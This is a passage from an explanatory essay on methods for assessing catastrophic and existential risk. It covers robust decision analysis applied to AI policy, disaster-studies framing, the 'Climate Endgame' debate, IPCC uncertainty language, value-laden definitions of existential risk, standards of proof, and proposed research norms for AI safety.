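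The method can also show which assumption a conclusion depends on. When the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government agencies calculated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that, without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

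### Two policies and three futures

An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for AI. A government must choose between letting companies develop AI at full speed and requiring each new generation of systems to pass safety tests before work on the next begins. It scores each policy's results out of 100 and wants at least 50.

| Policy | AI is easy to control | Hard to control, with early warnings | Hard to control, without warning |
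|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Tests first | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The full-speed policy meets the goal in one future, and the policy of testing first meets it in two. Analysts also compare regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. The largest regret is 40 for full speed and 20 for testing first, so testing first is more robust on both measures, even though it is the worse policy if AI is easy to control.

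Running the analysis backward shows what someone would have to believe to choose full speed. It has the higher expected score only if

20 × P(easy) > 40 × P(warnings) + 10 × P(no warning).

Full speed is therefore better whenever the chance of easy control is above two-thirds, and tests first is better whenever it is below one-third, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of easy control at 25% and the chance of disaster without warning at 1%, while another puts both at 30%. Both advisers should choose tests first because they both put the chance of easy control below one-third, even though their estimates of disaster without warning differ thirtyfold.

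Neither policy reaches 50 in the third future, so the analysts would look for additional measures, such as the emergency plans that Somani and colleagues recommend. They might also make the policy adaptive, like the water plan. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators need the capacity to act early, scale up their response and adjust it as conditions change. This capacity helps most if warnings arrive in time.

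The method cannot determine how bad each outcome is. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might replace the 0 and 10 in the last column with −10,000 and −9,000. Tests first would then be better whenever the chance of disaster without warning was above about 2%, however likely AI was to be easy to control. Suppose two other advisers both put the chance of easy control at 90%, but one puts the chance of disaster without warning at 0.1% and the other at 5%. With the original scores, both should choose full speed, but with the new ones, the second should choose tests first. *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (2014) makes a similar point about climate policy, where people with different ethical views may reject any ranking based on costs and benefits.

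The result also depends on which futures the analysts include. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly continuing could lead to human extinction, while a country that wrongly halts loses the benefits of AI and may fall behind others that ignore the treaty. The table has no column for a future in which a rival ignores the rules. Suppose that full speed scores 60 in that future and tests first scores 20. Each policy then meets the goal in two futures out of four and has a largest regret of 40, so testing no longer has an advantage.

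The share of futures in which a policy succeeds is also not its probability of success. The water plan failed in 120 of 200 cases, but that does not mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because the analysts did not need to assign a probability to each case. They could at least calculate the costs with a model of the region's water supply. Nobody has a comparable model of how safety tests affect human survival, so the scores in a real version of the table would have to come largely from expert judgement.

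## Disaster studies: the dispute over catastrophic climate change

RAND's researchers mostly took one hazard at a time and asked whether it could kill everyone. Disaster researchers pay as much attention to the people exposed to a hazard as to the hazard itself, since earthquakes of the same strength can kill nobody in one city and flatten another. Some researchers now apply this approach to global catastrophes, and they have argued most publicly about climate change.

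### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Disaster researchers usually divide risk into three parts. The hazard is the event that could do harm, exposure is the people and property in its path, and vulnerability is their tendency to suffer harm when it arrives. In the European Environment Agency's example of drought damage to farms, the hazard is how often droughts come and how severe they are, the exposure is the farmland, and the vulnerability depends on how well the crops tolerate drought and whether farmers can irrigate.

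The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, adds that people's responses shape all three. For example, two hypothetical islands could have identical volcanoes but very different societies.

| | Northern island | Southern island |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: chance of an eruption each year | 1% | 1% |
| Exposure: people living within reach | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Response: share who leave in time | None | 90% |
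| Vulnerability: share of those still there who die | 30% | 10% |
| Deaths if the volcano erupts | 30,000 | 200 |
| Average deaths per year | 300 | 2 |

The same eruption would kill 150 times as many people on the northern island, but a geologist who studied only the volcanoes would rate the islands equally dangerous. For the same reason, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020), in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, ask IPCC authors not to write "flood risk" when they mean only how often floods occur and how big they are.

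Responses can also add to the danger. If a false alarm made half of the southern evacuees stay at home next time, the eruption would kill 1,100 people instead of 200. Reisinger and colleagues count the possibility that a climate policy will fail, or will harm something else, as a risk in its own right. One proposed policy is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis suggesting that spraying could be less harmful than the warming it offsets in the typical case but more harmful in the worst case, because temperatures would rise rapidly if the spraying were interrupted.

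Multiplying the parts is a simplification, because they affect one another. For example, a cyclone that destroys power lines makes people more vulnerable to a later heatwave by leaving them without cooling.

### From lethal events to failing systems

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write existential risk as a product of the same three parts:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

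"Governing Boring Apocalypses" criticises the field for concentrating on hazards, looking for single events that could destroy humanity directly. It argues that humanity could also be destroyed without such an event, because if societies are fragile enough, a minor shock, or a series of them, might start a collapse. The paper calls these slower and less spectacular routes "boring apocalypses". ÓhÉigeartaigh's finding that most hazards would probably not kill everyone on their own gives this argument some support.

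Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for regular food. Others come from omission, as when governments build no asteroid defences, or from negligence, as when the world comes to rely on a few staple crops. A few are deliberate. Nuclear powers that keep missiles ready to launch on warning accept a higher chance of accidental war because they think readiness deters an attack. Governments can reduce some of these vulnerabilities, for example by funding asteroid defences or changing launch policies, but they cannot remove the need for food.

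This approach helps little against a hazard like vacuum decay, which would kill everyone however well they had prepared. The formula is also imprecise. Nobody has specified a unit for humanity's vulnerability, and the categories overlap so much that Liu and colleagues list AI as a hazard in one place, a vulnerability in another and an exposure in a third. An analyst could explain any collapse afterwards by saying the society must have been vulnerable. The formula is more useful for reminding analysts what to examine than for calculating a probability.

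Avin, Wintle and colleagues offer a more practical checklist in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*. They say a global catastrophe involves the failure of a critical system that people depend on, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. An asteroid would cause a global catastrophe if nobody could deflect it and the dust from its impact spread worldwide, blocking sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply.

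Avin and colleagues classified eight scenarios in this way and found that an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all cause mass starvation by dimming the sun. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a dark period in the next century is 0.01% from an asteroid, 1% from a volcano and 3% from nuclear war. A perfect asteroid defence would barely change the total of about 4%, while a way to produce food with little sunlight would help in all three cases. They caution that a measure is not a priority merely because it helps against several threats, since its cost and chance of working also matter.

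Their table leaves out the failures of prevention, which proved hard to classify. It has a single entry for natural pandemics, but a pandemic that began because nobody paid for veterinary surveillance calls for different policies from one that began with a laboratory escape. A laboratory escape could involve a careless worker, an understaffed institution or weak international monitoring. Beard and colleagues accept much the same account of how catastrophes happen but note that most studies still treat each threat separately.

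### The "Climate Endgame" dispute

Kemp and colleagues applied this approach to climate change in August 2022. They called the possibility that warming will lead to worldwide collapse or eventual extinction "dangerously underexplored" and proposed that the IPCC write a special report on it.

Kemp and colleagues gave several reasons for concern. The world was then on track to warm by 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100. The climate might also respond more strongly than expected. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, but they cite an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5°C. Harm could also grow faster than temperature. In one study they cite, the yearly chance that the top four maize-producing regions lose more than a tenth of their output rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

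They were more concerned about what such losses might set off. Governments might ban food exports, prices would jump, and fragile states could slide into conflict. A warmer world might also be less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Researchers had paid little attention to such chains of events. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine, migration and conflict.

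In October 2022, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that extreme scenarios were already prominent. The highest emissions scenarios, which many researchers now consider implausible, accounted for about half of the mentions of scenarios in recent IPCC reports on the effects of climate change. Kemp and colleagues had themselves relied on a scenario with somewhat lower emissions, in which the world has no climate policy and still burns a great deal of coal in 2100. They used it to project that about 2 billion people will live in places with an average temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now.

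Burgess and colleagues thought a more plausible high-end scenario would bring 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Estimates of the economic damage from that much warming range from about 2% to 15% of world output in 2100. Even under pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries. Burgess and colleagues agreed that researchers should study unlikely catastrophes but warned that exaggerated fears do harm, as when fears of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisations and China's one-child policy. John Halstead, who assessed whether climate change threatens humanity's survival, found it very unlikely to cause extinction directly.

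In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered that an emissions scenario is not an assessment of catastrophe. They accepted that emissions as high as those in the scenarios now look unlikely, but argued that the same temperatures could follow if the Earth responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer. They also argued that lower levels of warming could lead to catastrophe if societies are fragile or react badly. They recommended open public deliberation, which also features in Cremer and Kemp's wider critique of the field, to guard against the dangerous policies that Burgess and colleagues feared.

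The two sides were counting different things. A study of wheat yields under the highest emissions examines an extreme hazard, but not how hungry people or frightened governments would respond. Burgess and colleagues showed that extreme hazards get plenty of attention, but judging by the count of health papers, extreme social effects do not. Estimates of economic damage cannot settle the matter because the models behind them mostly leave out cascading failures, though that omission is not evidence that such failures are likely.

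Kemp and colleagues also calculated how small risks could add up across five layers where disaster could arise: emissions, the Earth's response, the effects of climate change, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe. They added that the layers are not really independent. However, dependence cannot raise the total above 5%, because that is the sum of the five 1% chances.

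The calculation assumes that one layer going wrong is enough to cause a catastrophe, like an "or" gate in a fault tree. But high emissions do no harm unless the climate responds, and a failed harvest kills few people if societies can cope. Disaster researchers therefore multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which works like an "and" gate. If a catastrophe required all five layers to go wrong independently, each with a 1% probability, its probability would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The true probability is presumably between the "or" and "and" results, since a severe shock could make several layers fail together, but that range is too wide for the calculation to support either side.

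People still disagree about how much warming is plausible. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* reports that most worst-case estimates for 2100 are now 3°C or less, and complains that climate advocates still predict catastrophe, but now at 3°C instead of 5°C. Skeptical Science's *Getting climate risk wrong* maintains that nobody can yet rule out warming above 4°C, even if emissions follow the currently expected path.

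The Breakthrough Institute also points out that deaths per person from extreme weather and climate have fallen by a factor of at least 25 over roughly a century of warming. This is good evidence that vulnerability can fall faster than a hazard grows, but weaker evidence about a crisis in many regions at once. Most of the disasters behind those figures struck places that could get help from elsewhere.

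Other critics shared the concern but disagreed with the approach. The disaster researcher Kelman (2022) objected in *Connecting disciplines and decades* that his field had studied rare, severe events since at least the 1970s. Some of that work found that everyday disasters tend to do more cumulative harm than rare catastrophes, which makes it hard to persuade people to act on the rare ones. He also thought that Kemp and colleagues used the idea of tipping points (thresholds beyond which change becomes abrupt or irreversible) without mentioning the evidence against it. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) defended the idea in *Reply to Kelman* and noted that little of the older research had considered human extinction.

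Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga feared in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022) that the agenda could make climate change seem unsolvable and discourage people from acting. Kemp and colleagues had already looked at the research on frightening and hopeful messages and found mixed results.

### Likelihood and confidence

Part of the difficulty is describing an outcome that is severe, probably unlikely and poorly understood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two separate scales the IPCC uses.

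The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. Similar terms run down to "exceptionally unlikely", which means 1% or less. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and does not express probabilities. A rating depends on how much good evidence there is, whether it is consistent, and how far it and the experts agree.

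Someone might give a 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads and a 50% chance that a nationwide crop failure would bring down a particular government. Another thousand tosses would hardly change the first estimate, while one good study might move the second to 10% or 90%. A single number does not show this difference. Under the IPCC's rules, authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, and they should normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high.

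Authors should also judge causes and effects separately. Scientists might be very confident that thick smoke in the upper atmosphere would ruin harvests, but know little about the probability of the war that would put it there. Confidence also depends on how much a statement claims. Reisinger and colleagues explain that authors can be highly confident that further warming will increase a risk, even with only medium confidence in how much change to expect.

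Authors have to describe the evidence and reasoning behind each main finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that authors write down their own judgements before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

The likelihood scale suits existential risk poorly. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from zero to 1%, so a 1 in 200 chance of extinction would get the same label as a 1 in 200 million chance. Authors who know too little to give a likelihood could report only low confidence, which a hurried reader might take to mean "improbable". However, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on extreme outcomes, in words if they have no numbers, and to reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern.

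The IPCC may not be the best body to study catastrophic climate outcomes. In a reply to two other critics, Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that it is slow and that its need for consensus tends to produce lowest-common-denominator results. They still preferred it because few other bodies have as much legitimacy, credibility and experience.

### Cascades, sparse data and past collapses

To estimate the chance of a global cascade, researchers would have to know how much each failure raises the chance of others. As in AI risk models, the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of factors. For example, 20 factors have 380 possible one-way links between them. Kemp and colleagues cite one attempt to map the evidence linking climate change and food insecurity to deaths, conflict and emigration, which drew on just 41 studies.

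Small errors in the strength of the links can also change the result completely. Suppose that each failure causes *R* further failures on average. If *R* is below 1, a single initial failure leads on average to

1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

failures in total, including itself. That makes 2 failures if *R* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 20 if it is 0.95. If *R* is above 1, the cascade may never stop. Researchers would therefore need to know *R* to within a few per cent to tell a bad year from a global collapse, and nobody can measure the links between food, finance and politics that precisely.

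Kemp and colleagues propose adapting existing models, such as those built to understand the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and running standard catastrophic scenarios through them. They expect the results to be only a rough guide to probability. But the tests might show which goods would run short first or where an export ban would do the most damage, and governments could use that information however likely the scenario is.

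Historical collapses are the only direct evidence of how whole societies fail. Researchers have linked fairly small regional climate changes to the collapse or transformation of earlier societies, and there is some evidence that societies recovered more slowly from shocks as they approached collapse. But estimating how dangerous droughts are requires counting the societies that survived them as well as those that collapsed. If 20 societies collapsed during droughts and another 20 survived similar ones, the collapse rate is 50%. With 980 survivors, it is 2%.

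The historical cases are open to revision. Avin and colleagues used Easter Island as an example of a society that ruined its own food supply by cutting down too many palms, an account that researchers now dispute. Writers also disagree about how quickly societies usually collapse. Liu and colleagues draw on both Jared Diamond, who described collapse as potentially slow, and Niall Ferguson, who argued that a complex society can fall apart suddenly after a slight disturbance. Each may be right about some societies, but a government looking for warning signs would need to know which pattern to expect.

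Past collapses were also regional, so people elsewhere could take in migrants, resume trade and preserve useful knowledge. Modern trade can bring food to a country whose crops have failed, but it can also spread a shortage, especially when many countries depend on the same few suppliers. Researchers cannot learn from ancient societies which effect would be stronger in a severe global crisis.

Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that premodern cases must be interpreted with care. They recommend studying how the effects of a particular climate hazard varied with population density, inequality and form of government, so that researchers can compare past and present societies within one framework. Researchers could learn a good deal from such work about what makes a society vulnerable, but not whether humanity would recover if every region collapsed at once, because in every past case some regions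 did not collapse.

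## Proposals for definitions, values and standards of proof

Suppose civilisation collapsed, farming never returned, and a few million people lived on as hunter-gatherers until the species died out. Many writers on existential risk would call this an existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk* (first posted in December 2021 and reissued as a book chapter in 2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reply that whether it is one depends on what you value. They doubt that a field can assess risks rigorously while its central term depends on the assessor's ethics.

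### Definitions that depend on values

Cremer and Kemp examine three definitions of an existential risk.

| Source | An existential risk is one that could cause |
|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, 2013 | The early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, 2015 | The loss of a large fraction of expected value |
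| Toby Ord, 2020 | The destruction of humanity's long-term potential |

To find the expected value of the future, you multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results.

The argument in *Democratising Risk* runs as follows:

1. All three definitions concern the loss of a good future, not the deaths of people alive now.
2. To tell whether humanity has lost a good future, an assessor needs a view of what makes a future good.
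3. People disagree about that, so two assessors who agree on every fact can still disagree about which events are existential risks.
4. The definitions also leave open how much potential humanity must lose, and how sure an assessor must be that the loss is permanent.
5. Other researchers therefore cannot replicate an assessment unless they share its author's assumptions.

Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on the assessor's values. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of settling the galaxy and will otherwise stay on Earth. A permanent ban on spaceflight would remove that chance without killing anyone. If staying on Earth has a value of 1, an assessor who values a settled galaxy at a million puts the expected value of the future at about 10,001 before the ban and 1 after it. For this assessor, the ban destroys 99.99% of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe.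 An assessor who values a settled galaxy at only 2 puts the loss at about 1%.

In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader was unsure whether losing a small chance of a vast future should be called a catastrophe. Another thought it clearly should, because that small chance accounts for much of the expected value. There was also a complaint that the paper's definition relies entirely on the word "value", which is opaque.

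Assessors can disagree about probabilities as well as values. An assessor who agreed that a settled galaxy was worth a million, but gave it only a 1 in 100 million chance, would also put the loss at about 1%. Greaves asks what kind of probabilities a definition based on expected value should use.

Cremer and Kemp think that one set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", has shaped the field. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future). Bostrom's definition puts a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology in the same class as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of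 philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and another in which 90% of 760 transhumanists were men. Neither survey shows what most people think about the far future. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they object to relying on it alone.

### In defence of value-based definitions

Value-based definitions have the clear advantage of covering disasters that leave survivors. A permanent global dictatorship might kill few people and still be among the worst things that could happen. Ord's definition is also broader than it sounds. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that "humanity" is not meant to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

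One can give extinction great weight without accepting the whole techno-utopian approach. If Earth's population stayed at 8 billion for the next 100,000 years and people lived for 80 years, 10 trillion people would live in that time. Even if each counted for only 1% as much as a person alive today, together they would count for more than twelve times as much as the present population. Cremer and Kemp accept that quite different ethical views have reason to avoid extinction. There is less agreement about the other outcomes that the definitions cover.

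Ord would postpone that disagreement. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. The objection is weak for a large asteroid, which would prevent nearly every future that anyone wants, and they more or less concede this. It is much stronger for a proposal to slow down technology, which a transhumanist may see as a threat and others may see as protection.

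One reader responded to the hunter-gatherer example in the comments on Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The reader wrote that nearly half of all children would die in a world without industry, and that such a future is abhorrent. That is a good reason to prevent it, but it is also a value judgement of the kind that Cremer and Kemp say the definition conceals.

### Separating ethics from risk assessment

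Their remedy is to divide the subject into four.

| Area | What it studies |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Whether human extinction would be bad, and why |
| Existential ethics | Which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future |
| Catastrophic risk | What causes global catastrophes, and how likely they are |
| Extinction risk | What could lead to human extinction, including by way of lesser catastrophes, and how likely it is |

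Researchers could then study the last two without first settling the ethics. The division would also prevent some mistakes. For example, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

Permanent dictatorship does not fit neatly into any of the four areas because it involves both values and predictions. Cremer and Kemp suggest beginning with dystopias that most ethical views would reject. A researcher could also describe an outcome in neutral terms, such as one government ruling everyone for a thousand years, and estimate its probability without saying how bad it would be. Choosing which outcomes to estimate would still require some ethical judgment.

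For that reason, Cremer and Kemp also want authors to state their moral and empirical assumptions. They prefer Bostrom's open commitment to transhumanism to an abstract definition that hides a similar commitment, because openness lets readers see what they might reject. They find a hidden empirical assumption in Ord's advice on AI. He considers AI the largest existential risk, yet recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying or halting its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that he and others assume nobody can stop a powerful technology. As a counterexample, they cite a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. A commenter on Cremer's post complained that they never presented the case for the usual alternative, developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

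### Who should judge which risks to take

Measures against existential risk can do great harm themselves. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, so that officials can stop anyone who is about to use a civilisation-destroying technology. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring dictator would find such ideas useful. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. (Governments that are coping badly may also reach for such powers more often.)

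They therefore want citizens' assemblies and similar bodies to consider policies before governments adopt them. *Democratising Risk* gives three reasons: everyone bears the risk and should have a say, voters are likely to block extreme measures, and diverse groups make better judgements. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) also argue that extreme climate risks need to be governed democratically.

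The claim about better judgements relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore has used to defend democracy. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives roughly the following example. Four possible solutions to a problem score 25, 50, 75 and 100. Ann can improve a 25 to a 50 and a 75 to a 100, while Bob can only improve a 50 to a 75. Ann is better on average, but a team of identical Anns that starts at 25 gets stuck at 50, while Ann and Bob together reach 100.

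Romaniega argues that the theorem's assumptions make this result almost inevitable. The theorem assumes that nobody makes a solution worse, that somebody can always improve on any solution except the best, and that the rival team consists of copies of one person. Without the copies and with more realistic assumptions, Romaniega finds that ability matters more than diversity, though diversity still has some value. The theorem also assumes that everyone scores the solutions in the same way. This is a problem for Cremer and Kemp, whose argument begins with people valuing different futures.

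Their other two reasons, that democracies prevent famines and that they are less likely to go to war, do not need the theorem. But those findings come from comparing forms of government, so they cannot show that a citizens' assembly would judge an influenza experiment better than virologists would.

A narrower role for the public is easier to defend. In the dispute over the collider at Brookhaven, physicists could calculate a bound on the risk, but they had no special authority to decide how small the risk had to be. An assembly could have considered that question, though its members would still have depended on how experts presented the figures. The survey of college graduates about extinction showed that presentation can change people's estimates enormously. A commenter on Cremer's post also pointed out that future generations have a great deal at stake but cannot take part, a difficulty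 the paper does not address.

Cremer's post was mainly about the paper's reception. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication because they feared offending the field's few large funders. Several funders replied that they welcomed such criticism, and some offered to pay for more. Other readers thought the paper covered too much and made too many claims without arguing for them. Even if the fear of offending funders was groundless, it could distort the literature by leading scholars to withhold objections, which would make the field look more united than it is.

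### How much evidence a warning needs

Writers also disagree about how much evidence should support a prediction of catastrophe. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, wrote that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) seems to hold the reverse, arguing in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

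Sagan tried to meet his own standard. He and his colleagues modelled several dozen possible nuclear wars, varied the uncertain inputs, and presented their findings to almost 100 scientists before announcing them publicly.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol warned that cold weather might make seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. The engineers could not prove the seals would fail, but a serious chance was reason enough to wait. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* made a similar mistake in 2023 when they dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Leading researchers had raised the concern, and the editors could not have been certain enough that those researchers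 were wrong.

Both standards can be right, because believing a prediction takes more evidence than acting on it. Suppose you give a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 1,000, and preventing it would cost 1% as much as the catastrophe itself. The precaution is worth taking once the probability passes 1%. To reach 1%, you need evidence about 10 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. To reach 95%, when you might say you believe the prediction, you need evidence about 19,000 times as likely. If the catastrophe were 100 times worse and the precaution cost the same, the precaution would be worth taking without any new evidence, but believing the prediction would take as much evidence as before.

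Sagan applied both standards in the same article. He admitted that nobody could know that the worst would follow a nuclear war, but he thought it "wise to contemplate the worst" in such a serious matter. The superpowers then had about 18,000 strategic warheads. He recommended cutting their arsenals below the level that could set off a climatic catastrophe, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

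Sagan's wording does not fit this reconciliation, because he wrote that apocalyptic predictions need stronger evidence "to be taken seriously", and Price asks for them to be taken seriously. How much this conflict matters depends on what taking a prediction seriously involves, since funding a study costs far less than halting an industry. Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is worse, and criminal courts, which let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse.

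Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set aside existential risk from AI. This seems right for research and monitoring, where a false alarm mostly wastes money. It is less clear for a measure like Bostrom's surveillance system, which could itself lead to a catastrophe.

Price suggests the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. It is unclear what period of AI development corresponds to one flight. The limit is also lenient by the test Kent applied to colliders, since a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

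### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss justifies action at a low probability, an even larger one seems to justify action at almost any probability. Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story in which a stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 10¹⁸ happy days in return. If Pascal values the wallet at ten happy days and goes by expected value, he should hand it over if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance that the stranger will deliver. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more days.

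Existential risk raises the same difficulty because the future could be so large. Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people would live over the next ten million years if the population stayed constant. Bostrom considered a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future. Reducing the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10³² lives. Saving a billion people today is negligible by comparison. Since almost any choice might very slightly affect the chance of extinction, every decision would depend on these tiny probabilities.

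Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In other cases, Price would rely on the expertise of those who raise a concern. Cremer and Kemp had already objected that the first answer only avoids the problem. It gives no guidance on risks that really are improbable, and it works for AI only if we trust the estimates.

They suggest a probability threshold below which the field would not spend resources on a risk. This would avoid Pascal's mugging, but any particular threshold is hard to justify. Suppose it is one in a million. With 500 trillion future lives at stake, a risk just above the threshold counts as about 500 million expected deaths, and a risk just below it counts as none. The result also depends on how an analyst divides up the risks. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster this century passes the threshold, but the same risk divided into single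 years does not, at about 1 in 10 million each. Because of argument failure, nobody can say with much confidence which side of the threshold a very small probability is on.

Cremer and Kemp also mention a plausibility test from the philosopher Gregor Betz that doesn't require a number. A scenario is plausible if it is consistent with our background knowledge. The stranger's magic fails this test, and dangerous strangelets would probably have passed it in 1999. But many far-fetched scenarios are consistent with what we know, so the test would exclude fewer than busy researchers might want. Some philosophers prefer to accept that tiny chances of vast outcomes should outweigh everything else, a position known as fanaticism. A threshold is easier to defend as a way to ration researchers' time than as a principle about which risks matter.

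### Norms for AI safety research

A standard of proof is of little use unless other people can check the evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code for producing and checking claims about AI safety. The code draws on four traditions, none of which Navaie considers sufficient alone.

| Tradition | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
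| Open science | Plans registered before the results are known, shared code and data, replication | Targets for the worst case |
| Safety engineering | Several layers of protection, independent audits, structured arguments that a system is safe | A duty to publish |
| Severe testing, from the philosophy of science | The rule that a claim earns support by surviving real attempts to refute it | Rules on what to disclose |
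| Quantitative risk analysis | Scenarios, ranges of uncertainty, scored expert judgement | A standard for how much checking is enough |

The requirements become stricter as more depends on a claim. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, list what they are unsure of and disclose conflicts of interest. If a claim is meant to justify releasing a system or adopting a policy, the full code applies, including an independent attempt to refute the result. This partly satisfies both Price and Sagan, since a speculative warning can get a hearing by meeting only the basic requirements but needs much stronger support before anyone bases an expensive decision on it.

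Full openness could expose trade secrets or help people misuse AI, so Navaie allows four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with sensitive details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee with an outside member would have to record who could misuse the material, how much harm that might do, and when to reconsider the level of disclosure. Anthropic could have given vetted outsiders access to the evidence it removed from METR's published assessment.

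Navaie found little sign that researchers already work this way. In a pilot study of ten AI safety papers, nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only person classifying them. A separate review scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on each principle, and none scored above 0 for structured accounts of uncertainty. Navaie reports that independent verification also scored close to zero, but the published group scores average about 0.6, which is still low.

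Nobody has yet shown that following the code makes research more reliable. Navaie proposes comparing papers that follow it with similar papers that don't, to see which hold up better when other teams try to replicate them. Getting companies to adopt it may be harder, because a company that invites hostile checks of its safety claims takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie suggests that conferences require such checks before accepting important safety claims, and that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent ones.
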